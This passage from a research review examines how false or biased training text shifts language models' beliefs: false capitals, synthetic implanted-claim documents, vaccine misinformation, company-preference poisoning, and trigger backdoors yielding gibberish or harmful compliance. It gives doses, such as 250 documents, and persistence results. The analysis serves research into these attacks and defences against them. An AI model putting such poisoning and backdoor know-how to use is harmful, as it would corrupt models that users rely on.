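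Peng and colleagues' result seems a better guide than that of *Layer of Truth*, because they chose topics that differ in popularity, whereas the 52 questions in *Layer of Truth* are nearly all common knowledge. Their result also agrees with the prompt experiments, in which models' answers were harder to change on facts that appeared often in training. However, search frequency only approximates the amount of training text, and a model's error in their study may not be the specific falsehood it was trained on.

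### A corpus with nothing else in it

Every text in the corpus that Churina and colleagues built is about one of the 52 questions. When counter-text makes up 10% of the new text on each question, it also makes up 10% of the whole new corpus. Claim share and corpus share are therefore equal here, though they differ enormously in ordinary training. The 10%, 50% and 90% figures are best read as claim shares.

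The effect of including a claim in a given share of texts may also change when those texts are mixed with unrelated ones. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that when knowledge-rich text is mixed into other data, the amount a model learns from it can jump at a threshold that depends on the mixing ratio and the model's size. The amount of text that works in a concentrated corpus therefore can't simply be scaled down in proportion for a diluted one.

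Such narrow training damages the model in other ways. When the researchers gave a late checkpoint of the 3-billion-parameter model its own false answer about France and asked for an explanation, it produced a forum post asking for restaurant tips in Marseille. The same model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for an everyday scene, fell from 52.9% to averages of 37 to 41%, depending on the mix.

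Narrow training alone seems enough to explain this decline, though Churina and colleagues blame the false text. The score of a copy they trained in the same way without any false text also dropped by 15 to 17 points at the later checkpoints, to about 36 to 38%.

In another setting, contradiction itself did seem to do harm. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) describes GPT-2 models that learned 2,000 facts, then 1,000 new ones, and then 1,000 statements contradicting the new ones. The last stage badly damaged the models' memory of the original 2,000 unrelated facts. Here too, the conflicting statements came all at once, with no ordinary text around them.

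### Capitals in a guessing game

The tests so far ask for the altered fact more or less directly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined whether a false answer carries over to a task that depends on the fact. They trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each targeted country. For each model, they also trained a control on the same number of additional true statements.

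The direct test compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals after openings such as "The capital of France is". The false capital was more probable in 95.8 to 100% of these comparisons, depending on the model.

The game uses a board of eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. A program asks the model seven times whether the country's capital is one of four listed cities, using a different list each time. Each city appears in a different combination of the lists, and the program picks the city whose combination best fits the model's answers. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer alone doesn't change the pick. The program's rule is fixed, so two models can get different picks on the same board only if they give different answers.

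| Model | False capital wins direct comparison | False capital picked, control | False capital picked, false training | True capital picked, control | True capital picked, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
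| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Training on false answers raised the rate of picking the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. In most of the models, accuracy fell by more than that rate rose, and in Gemma it fell by 26.4 points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest overall match can be a third city, so the training can cause a wrong pick that looks unrelated to the false claim.

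Part of the contrast arises because the direct test counts only wins, not their margins. In the corpus for the two smallest models, each targeted country had 465 true statements, so with 1,000 false statements, 68% of the total were false. The false capital won every comparison, but it averaged only 61% of the two capitals' combined score in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 57% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

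With 500 false statements, the claim share was 52%. The false capital then won 54.5% of comparisons in both models, and its average share in the larger one was 42.5%. With 100 false statements, the claim share was 17.7% and the smaller model's average was 17.4%. The scores average log-probabilities over the tokens of each name, so they aren't exact probabilities. Even so, this is one of the closer fits to frequency matching in these experiments, and it suggests that after a few hundred new statements, the models' earlier knowledge of these capitals had little effect in this kind of sentence.

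Question format accounts for much of the rest. When the smallest model had to choose directly from the eight cities, it chose the false capital 94.5% of the time. When it was asked a single yes-or-no question that distinguished the true capital from the false one, it gave the answer that fit the false capital on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% for models with truthful training. So most of the effect had disappeared before the program combined any answers. All the training sentences were plain statements of the form "the capital of X is Y", the kind of text that Zhang, Li and Wu found hard for models to reason from.

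Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the false claim that Berlin is Chile's capital, then asked it which currency is used in Chile's capital. When it had to give only the answer, it said the Chilean peso. When it had to name the capital first, it said Berlin and the euro. Across 231 such questions, the false city's currency or continent appeared 63 times when the capital came first and once when the model gave only the answer. A model can recall Chile's currency without using its capital, so the correct short answers don't show that it had rejected the false claim.

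A medical example shows the same gap. After training on documents that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, Qwen3.5-9B preferred the false location in all 12 targeted comparisons, yet it still correctly answered both questions about the spleen's position in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Its overall MMLU score fell by 8 points, but a model trained on true statements about the spleen lost nearly as much. As with HellaSwag, most of the drop came from training on a narrow topic rather than from the false claims.

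A correct direct answer can also be misleading. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smaller model, 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one involved these apparently unaffected facts. On these facts, the true capital's lead over the false one had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token.

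### Arson arrests in the Australian bushfires

Real misinformation usually contains more than one wrong detail. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model (Qwen2.5-1.5B, according to their appendix) on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. The false posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a lower concentration than in the corpus about capitals.

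Each model then answered 12 questions about the fires, with three training runs per condition. After training on the false posts, 15 of the 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. The number of such answers after the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 per run. Of the 15, 13 were responses to the ten questions that didn't mention arson.

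Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of them. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described arrests for arson led to the same claim in 58% of answers when the number was 24 and in 67% when it was 183. Passages that described charges never led to that claim with either number. Each percentage is based on only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in every run.

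The models also mostly stopped repeating the false number, but it still seemed to influence their answers. When asked how many people faced charges, they answered exactly 183 in 22 of 48 cases at first and in 3 of 48 after further training. The researchers also compared each answer with two thresholds, 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24. Answers fell on the wrong side in 78 of 96 comparisons at first and in 86 after further training. However, this number also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so general drift explains part of the increase. Even the models trained on corrected posts were wrong in 48 of 96 comparisons at the end, and none of the final models gave the correct count.

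This is a weaker test of a well-known fact than the one on capitals. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had probably learned little about the police figures beforehand, so the posts may have added new claims more than they replaced learned ones.

### Training on the truth afterwards

If false text can displace a known answer, true text might restore it. In a 2025 abstract, Churina and colleagues listed whether clean data can reverse the changes among the things to measure, and described ways of reversing them as ongoing work. Tian and Rizoiu ran such a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using new sets of capitals.

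False claims did not fade when models were trained further on text that didn't contradict them. After 2,048 further updates on text about other countries, models trained on a false capital gave it in 146 of 165 answers, up from 121. Llama and Gemma models also kept nearly all their false answers after training on fresh, unrelated text.

Training on true statements about the targeted countries restored the direct answers. In one experiment, models first trained on data in which every true statement had been replaced with a false one. After an equally long stage of truthful training, they preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons, but in the game they picked it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models that had never trained on the false statements reached 88.4% after the same truthful stage.

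Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a correction that restored the answer but not the decisions. According to their appendix, the falsely trained models still picked the true capital on 81 to 94% of boards before the correction. The decisions were therefore mostly correct until the truthful training damaged them. An equal amount of training on other text did less harm in every run.

The models had become almost unable to answer the yes-or-no questions. They said "true" about half the time, whether or not it was correct, and did badly even when both capitals were in the same group, so that believing in either one would have led to the same answer. Lingering belief in the false capital can't explain the collapse, since the program picked that city on only 25 of 825 boards. The experiment, which used one small model and three runs, doesn't identify the cause. Similar tests on Llama and Gemma don't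 either, because truthful training spoiled those models' decisions even if they had never trained on falsehoods.

The outcome was much milder when the original false training had kept 465 true statements about each country alongside the 1,000 false ones, a mix closer to that of a web corpus. Truthful training then brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. But the true capital led by only about 4.5 to 5.1 in log-probability, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in models without the false training. When the researchers told the corrected models to play as if the false capital were the right one, the program picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for models that had never trained on the false statements.

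## Implanted claims: plausibility and the number of documents

*Believe It or Not* surrounded each false claim with invented background, whereas the false capitals appeared in bare sentences that didn't explain why Berlin would be the capital of France. The paper also varied the number of documents and used claims that ranged from believable to ridiculous.

### Documents from an invented world

The documents for each claim were based on a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In one description, Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022 that removed abortion rights from the state constitution. It passed by 52% to 48% because turnout in rural counties was unexpectedly high. In reality, voters rejected the amendment. A language model then listed types of document that might mention such a vote, including news articles and textbooks, wrote documents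 of those types, and revised each one once.

In the main runs, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, all about a single claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and were consistent with the invented world, while realism mattered much less. The original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers.

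The researchers sorted their 24 claims into four classes, partly by whether the events came before or after the model's cutoff date.

| Class | Conflict with earlier training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | None | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | Reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
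| Subtle | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Scores for the first class can be misleading, because the model often chose the false version even before it was trained on the implanted claims. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so it seemed more likely that those events had never happened.

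### Tests of belief

The simplest test is an open question about the claim. A second model judges whether the answer fits the false account or the true one, and the researchers leave out ambiguous answers. Other tests check whether the model applies the claim. For instance, if it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers might ask it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

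They also challenged the models directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The Kansas model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Most beliefs persisted, but some of the egregious ones did not. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

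Longer reasoning made little difference. With up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B switched between the true and false accounts partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. A search result that gave the true account substantially lowered belief in the false one. But a search result that gave the false account changed the original model's answers about as much, so the drop seems to reflect how strongly models follow retrieved text in general.

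### From 500 documents to 40,000

The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. They tested nothing in between, so the number needed for a given claim could be anywhere in that range. At 10,000 documents, belief in the subtle and before-cutoff claims was already high on open and multiple-choice questions. Beyond that, belief in egregious claims kept rising, as did scores on a harder test in which the model reads the full true and false accounts and chooses between them.

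A run with fewer documents also has fewer training steps, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of steps fixed and repeated a smaller set of documents. With 2,000 documents, the model saw each one about 20 times. For the more plausible claims, this worked about as well as 40,000 different documents, which suggests that the amount of training on these claims matters more than the number of different documents. But for one egregious claim, the belief rate fell from 80% to 50%.

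The variety of the documents also affected how widely a model applied a claim. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on tasks that depended on the claim indirectly.

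The required number of documents also depends on the training method, so the range of 2,000 to 10,000 could shift considerably with a different setup. The researchers normally trained a small set of added weights. When they shrank this set to nearly the minimum, 40,000 documents had a much weaker effect, and the model needed ten passes through them to believe the claims strongly.

### From one document per claim to 500

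A smaller experiment seems to show an effect from far fewer documents. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false claims, stating each document's claim in the prompt before it. They then tested the model by putting 80 new false claims in the prompt. Their belief rate includes only answers that follow the claim without naming the prompt as its source.

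| Documents per training claim | Answers that follow the new claim | Answers that follow it without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

The paper's text gives the rate with one document as 8%, but its results table lists 8% for the original model and 21% for one document. The text is probably wrong. If the table is right, about half of the improvement came from the first document on each claim.

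These percentages can't be compared directly with those in *Believe It or Not*. The 80 test claims never appeared in the training documents, so the experiment measures how well the model learned to accept what the prompt states. One document per claim may be enough to start teaching that. The model also had about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, and it trained on 40 claims at once instead of one. The last column excludes answers that mention the prompt, a condition that doesn't apply to a claim stored only in the weights.

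Adding more claims raised the belief rate much more than adding documents about each one. Sutradhar and Roger report a separate experiment with 100 documents per claim, in which the belief rate on simple questions rose from 9% in the original model to 65% with 100 training claims and 86% with 10,000. For comparison, they also implanted individual claims in the ordinary way, using 10,000 documents for each.

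Claims about events after the cutoff were among the harder ones here. The model knew nothing about these events, so it tended to say that the information came from the prompt. Such claims should be easier to implant through training documents, because the model has no existing beliefs about the events to displace.

### Well-covered and thinly covered subjects

Earlier knowledge can also be weak because few documents cover the subject. This may be why Peng and colleagues found it easier to change what a model knew about obscure subjects, such as Lattice Semiconductor, than about popular ones, such as Nvidia. Each false text changed one detail, for example by moving Nvidia's headquarters from Santa Clara to Sacramento. The researchers turned these texts into questions and answers for fine-tuning, then asked the model about the altered detail several times in different ways.

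After 200 false samples, errors had risen about one and a half times as much for obscure subjects as for popular ones. Reaching the same level of error took about 40% fewer samples for obscure subjects.

Two hundred short samples is far fewer than the thousands of documents in *Believe It or Not*. So few were probably enough partly because the test questions closely resembled the training questions and the model had to reproduce only one detail. Any wrong answer also counted as an error, and the model was much smaller.

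Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons why facts about popular subjects are harder to change. A model may store a frequently repeated fact in many places, so that some copies survive, and related subjects may support one another. They found that false details about one popular subject spread to related ones, which shows that the subjects are linked. When errors about Nvidia had risen by about 42 points, errors about its competitor AMD had risen by about 15, several times the rise for unrelated subjects. For obscure subjects, errors about related subjects rose by less than 7.5 points even when errors about the subject itself had risen by about 65. These results show that links between subjects can spread an error, but they don't directly show that the links protect a fact.

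The idea of surviving copies predicts that larger models should resist better because they have more room for copies, and in this study they did. With 200 samples, the rise in errors was about 64% larger on obscure subjects and 37% larger on popular ones in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than in models with 70 or 72 billion. But *Believe It or Not* found no such protection in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and on some tests the larger models believed the false claims more strongly. Perhaps size helps against a few hundred samples but not against tens of thousands of documents. No experiment has tested this by training the same models on the same claims with both amounts of text.

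### How much a false claim contradicts

A claim's plausibility to a model depends on everything else the model has learned, including many facts that aren't directly about the claim. A wrong founding year for Lattice Semiconductor contradicts a line in a few company profiles, but hardly any other facts depend on the founding year.

The inverse cube law conflicts with a large part of astronomy. Under the real law of gravity, the time a planet takes to circle the Sun grows with its distance raised to the power 1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year lasts 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9, Earth years. With an inverse cube law and circular orbits, the time would grow with the square of the distance, and Jupiter's year would last about 27 Earth years. Every page that gives the length of Jupiter's year therefore contradicts the false law, even if it never mentions gravity.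 So do similar pages about the other planets, and many about moons and satellites.

This may be why egregious claims needed more varied documents. Repeating a false law teaches a model to state it, but one document can reconcile the law with only a few of the facts that contradict it. This would also explain why the model could use the inverse cube law in a calculation and then reject it when asked to look for mistakes.

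*Believe It or Not* also tried to measure each claim's plausibility before training, by giving the original model questions with one true and one false option and recording the probability of the false one. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in belief after training across the 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well. Some of the 60% must come from claims that the model already favoured, because the comparison uses the final level of belief and not the change.

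A simple calculation shows how the starting probability could affect the number of documents needed. Let p₀ be the probability of the false claim before training and p₁ the probability afterwards, and suppose that training adds a fixed amount s to the log-odds:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + s.

With s = 7, a claim that starts at 10% ends at about 99%, while one that starts at 0.01% ends at about 10%. The second claim needs an s of almost 14 to reach 99%. If each new document added equally to s, the less plausible claim would need about twice as many documents. Real training is less regular, and later documents probably add less than early ones.

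A claim can seem absurd to people but contradict few other facts. The claim that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic medal conflicts with the result of one race and with what the model knows about singers, but not with any law of nature. This might help explain why Mayne and colleagues could implant such claims so thoroughly.

Coverage also differs from plausibility. Many documents give Nvidia's founding year, but few other facts would have to change if it were wrong. An obscure physics result might appear in only a few papers yet follow from laws that thousands of other texts rely on. None of these experiments varied coverage and plausibility separately, so they can't show which makes a fact harder to overwrite.

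### New text with almost no opposition

In all three studies, the false text came in a concentrated block after pretraining, with little or nothing to contradict it. The web pages in *Believe It or Not* were a general sample, so they would rarely have mentioned the claim. Sutradhar and Roger used a language model to remove any hint of the true version from their documents. The clean text that Peng and colleagues added came from a general collection of Wikipedia articles, so it lowered the false samples' corpus share to as little as 1% but probably left their claim share close to 100%.

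So only what the models had learned earlier worked against the false claims. In ordinary pretraining, true documents would keep appearing among the false ones, and each would push the model back towards the truth. Even in fine-tuning, the false capitals won only about half of the direct comparisons when the training data contained nearly as many true statements as false ones.

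## False or biased text as a small share of pretraining

Some researchers have mixed altered text into the billions of tokens of ordinary text used for pretraining. Testing each amount of altered text requires training a new model from scratch, so there are few such experiments, and the largest model in them has 13 billion parameters.

### Mont Blanc taller than Everest

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that later work has reused. The researchers chose 100 comparisons and picked one side of each for the model to favour. Fifty compared competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the researchers picked the favoured product at random. The other fifty were factual, and the favoured answer was always wrong, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

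GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison, with an answer for each side. The researchers put forty of them into the training text as short dialogues in which an assistant gave the favoured answer, and kept ten for testing. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which the dialogues made up 0.1%. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization on clean data. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which a model gives the favoured answer a higher probability than the opposite one.

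After post-training, the models still leaned towards the favoured side more than models not trained on the dialogues, on both products and facts. Model size made no clear difference. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both, although Texas is more than one and a half times as large.

The text supporting each claim made up much less than 0.1% of the corpus. If the 100 million tokens were divided evenly among the 100 comparisons, each comparison got a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. Those 100 million tokens contained only 4,000 different dialogues, so each dialogue must have appeared hundreds of times.

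The claim share is harder to estimate. Many pages give the height of Everest or Mont Blanc, but few compare the two. The false dialogues probably far outnumbered the direct comparisons, but they may still have been a minority of the pages from which a reader could work out the answer.

These models were also trained for only about 5% of a full run for that design, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Some of the facts may therefore have been easier to displace than they would be in a fully trained model.

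Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares of altered text only for a different behaviour, in which a trigger (a particular string in the prompt) makes the model produce gibberish. That behaviour survived post-training when the altered text was 0.001% of the corpus. They didn't test the false comparisons at a tenth or a hundredth of the original share.

### Three pairs of companies

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did vary the amount of biased text, but only for preferences between companies. They took three pairs from the earlier study: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 of these in the training text and used the other 20 to test whether a model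 gave the answer a higher probability than the same answer with the company names swapped.

They trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter, with a separate model for each pair and dose. The table shows how many percentage points the added text contributed to the preference for the favoured company, averaged over the three pairs. Models of the same sizes trained without the added text scored between 51% and 57%, so they had almost no preference.

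| Parameters | 0.001% of corpus, before tuning | 0.01%, before tuning | 0.1%, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.01%, after tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
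| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, cutting the share of biased text to a hundredth reduced the effect by 84% in the smallest model but only 41% in the largest. The larger models were also trained on larger corpora, so the same share meant more biased text. At 0.001%, the smallest model saw about 26,000 tokens of it and the largest about 520,000. If each text was about 50 tokens long, the smallest model saw roughly 500 biased texts and the largest 10,000.

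At the highest dose, every model favoured the chosen company in about 72 to 74% of the tests, which seems low. The largest model would have seen each of the 40 texts about 26,000 times, or about a million exposures in total, and the rest of its corpus must have contained far fewer comparisons of Citroen and Renault. A model that matched frequencies across all such comparisons should have favoured Citroen nearly every time. Perhaps so much repetition taught the models those 40 texts without teaching a general preference, much as models trained on paraphrases of a single description learned the claim but applied it poorly.

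These preferences are also easier to create than a false belief about a documented fact. Whether Citroen is better than Renault has no settled answer, so the biased text had little opposing text to outweigh.

### After instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues then tuned every model on clean chat and safety data. At the 0.1% dose, the models kept 40%, 28%, 25%, 4% and 14% of the original shift, from the smallest model to the largest. The two largest models also kept the least at the lower doses. At 0.001%, where the original shift was much smaller, they kept 14% and 21% of it, while the three smaller models kept 60 to 66%.

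The remaining effects in the large models are close to the limit of what 20 test questions per pair can detect. In the 709-million-parameter model, the highest dose left a shift of 0.9 points and the lowest left 1.5, the opposite of the expected order. The difference between 4% and 14% is therefore probably noise. The gap between small and large models is better supported, because it appears at all three doses.

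The format of the biased text made little difference before tuning. The highest dose shifted preferences by 17 to 21 points whether the texts had user and assistant labels, question and answer labels, or no labels. After tuning, the largest model kept 2.6 points of the effect from the user-and-assistant texts, 2.2 from the question-and-answer texts and none from the unlabelled texts. Ordinary prose about companies rarely has such labels, so the result for unlabelled texts may be the most relevant to biased text that wasn't written with a chat model in mind.

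Tuning may not have removed the preference. The researchers tested the base models in the same format as the biased text but tested the tuned models in a chat format. The change of format could explain some of the loss if the larger models' preference was tied more closely to the kind of text they learned it from. Testing the tuned models in the original format would help separate the two explanations.

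Zhang and colleagues' results look more durable. Their false comparisons survived both fine-tuning and preference optimization in much larger models, with each claim making up about the same share of the corpus as at Graf and colleagues' lowest dose. But the two studies used different tuning data and mostly different comparisons. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a behaviour tied to a trigger survived post-training more often in larger models, the reverse of what Graf and colleagues found for preferences. One possible reason is that clean tuning data almost never contain the trigger, so tuning does little to change the model's response to it, whereas ordinary conversations do include requests for recommendations. Nobody has tested this explanation.

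### Vaccine misinformation among medical text

Medical misinformation is a better test of attested facts because much published research contradicts it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues used the Pile, a training corpus that includes the medical collection PubMed. They generated 150,000 articles of medical misinformation and replaced ordinary training text with some of them.

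According to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, one experiment replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by "4.8 percent". This could mean 4.8 percentage points, which would be a substantial effect, or a 4.8% rise relative to an already low rate, which would be slight.

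Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a press report, reports that more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when vaccine misinformation made up 0.01% of the corpus, and more than 7% were harmful at 0.001%. Cutting the share of misinformation tenfold lowered the rate by only about a third. But a model trained on clean text also makes medical errors, so some of these would have occurred without the false articles.

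Clinicians judged the models' text without knowing which model had written it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes the prompts as adversarial, so the rates may not apply to ordinary patients' questions. The measure also covers harmful content in general, so it doesn't show how often a model endorsed any particular false claim about vaccines.

Replacing a million tokens removed almost none of the correct text. According to the press report, the researchers considered 60 medical topics, which averaged well over 200,000 mentions each. If vaccines were an average topic and each false article counted as one mention, 2,000 articles would be about 1% of the mentions. This is a very rough estimate of the claim share. The true share could be much higher, since many documents that mention a vaccine don't discuss whether it is safe, or lower, since vaccines are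 probably a more common subject than most. A rise of 4.8 points from a claim share of 1% would mean that the false text had more influence than frequency matching predicts, but both numbers are too uncertain to support that conclusion.

The models trained on misinformation did as well as the others on standard benchmarks. The researchers detected harmful answers more successfully with a separate program that checks a model's medical statements against a database of known relationships, such as which drugs treat which conditions. According to the review, the program caught 91.9% of the harmful answers.

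Exams don't detect this kind of damage because they cover so many subjects. Tian and Rizoiu gave 14,042 exam questions to the Qwen3.5-9B model they had trained on false capitals. It scored 0.31 percentage points lower than a model trained on true capitals, a difference of about 44 questions, which is small enough to be due to chance.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that, for at least one kind of behaviour, the effect of false text doesn't depend on its share of the corpus, so a larger corpus doesn't need proportionally more of it. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 altered documents scattered at random through each corpus. In these documents a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, and the researchers tested whether the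 trained model also produced gibberish after the phrase.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The result differed little, even though the largest corpus was more than twenty times the size of the smallest.

The same happened in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the number of ordinary instruction examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The success rate depended on the number of altered examples and hardly at all on the number of ordinary ones.

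Frequency matching offers a simple explanation. Suppose that a corpus of N tokens contains k altered documents, and that opposing documents occur at a rate of r per token. The altered documents' claim share is then

c = k / (k + rN).

A rare trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so r is zero and c is 100%, however large N becomes. Adding ordinary pages lowers the poisoned share of the corpus but gives the model no evidence against the gibberish, because none of those pages contain the phrase. The fine-tuning data included as many refusals of harmful requests as altered examples, but none of the refused requests contained the trigger. A model could therefore fit both sets of examples by using the trigger to tell them apart.

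The formula doesn't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 did not, since the claim share was 100% in both cases. A model presumably needs a certain number of training steps on a new association to learn it. It can also lose the association later. In another test, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The behaviour slowly weakened, although none of the new text contradicted it.

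Souly and colleagues did not test whether these behaviours survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### The same count against an attested fact

For an attested fact, r is greater than zero, and a larger corpus normally contains more documents that state the truth. Suppose there is one such document per 10 million tokens. A corpus of 12 billion tokens then has 1,200 true documents, and one of 260 billion has 26,000. Adding 250 false documents gives them a claim share of 17% in the smaller corpus and 1% in the larger. A 17% share of the larger corpus would take about 5,400 false documents.

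Souly and colleagues expected a fixed number of examples to work across model sizes partly because larger models might need fewer examples to learn something. But a model that learns faster from false documents should also learn faster from true ones, so this gives false claims no obvious advantage.

Alber and colleagues assumed that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the corpus. They estimated that the same effect in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which keeps their share of the corpus at 0.001%. If the number needed were constant, it would be 2,000. The formula supports the higher estimate if the larger corpus has the same density of correct text about vaccines, but they did not train a model on a corpus that large.

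The table compares the doses. The first three counts assume 50 tokens per text.

| Altered text | Corpus share | Number of texts | Claim share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false comparison, such as Everest and Mont Blanc | 0.001% | about 20,000 | unknown, probably high among direct comparisons |
| One pair of companies, 65-million-parameter model | 0.001 to 0.1% | about 500 to 50,000 | unknown, probably high |
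| One pair of companies, 1.3-billion-parameter model | 0.001 to 0.1% | about 10,000 to 1 million | unknown, probably high |
| Vaccine misinformation | 0.001% | 2,000 | very roughly 1% of mentions |
| Gibberish after a trigger, 600-million-parameter model | 0.0035% | 250 | 100% |
| Gibberish after a trigger, 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | 250 | 100% |

Some of Graf and colleagues' models saw similar amounts of biased text in corpora of very different sizes, which allows a partial check of whether similar amounts have similar effects regardless of corpus size. About 260,000 biased tokens shifted the 65-million-parameter model's preferences by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 shifted the 709-million-parameter model's by 11.1, although its corpus was 11 times as large. With ten times as much biased text in each corpus, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Another pair of results fits less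 well, since about 600,000 biased tokens produced a shift of 16.0 points in the 150-million-parameter model, but 520,000 produced a shift of only 11.2 in the largest model.

Overall, the amount of biased text predicts these shifts better than its share of the corpus does. The number of biased documents needed to shift a model may therefore stay roughly constant as the corpus grows, for claims in plain language as well as for trigger phrases, at least before instruction tuning. But few other documents compare the companies in these claims, so the claims resemble trigger phrases in the most important respect, which is that little other training text competes with them.

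The effect of a fixed number of false samples has varied where opposing text or earlier knowledge is substantial. In fine-tuning experiments by Peng and colleagues, the same number of false samples did more damage on obscure topics than on popular ones. Tian and Rizoiu's two smallest models favored the false capitals in every direct comparison only once false statements clearly outnumbered true ones. Both studies started from models that had already finished pretraining.

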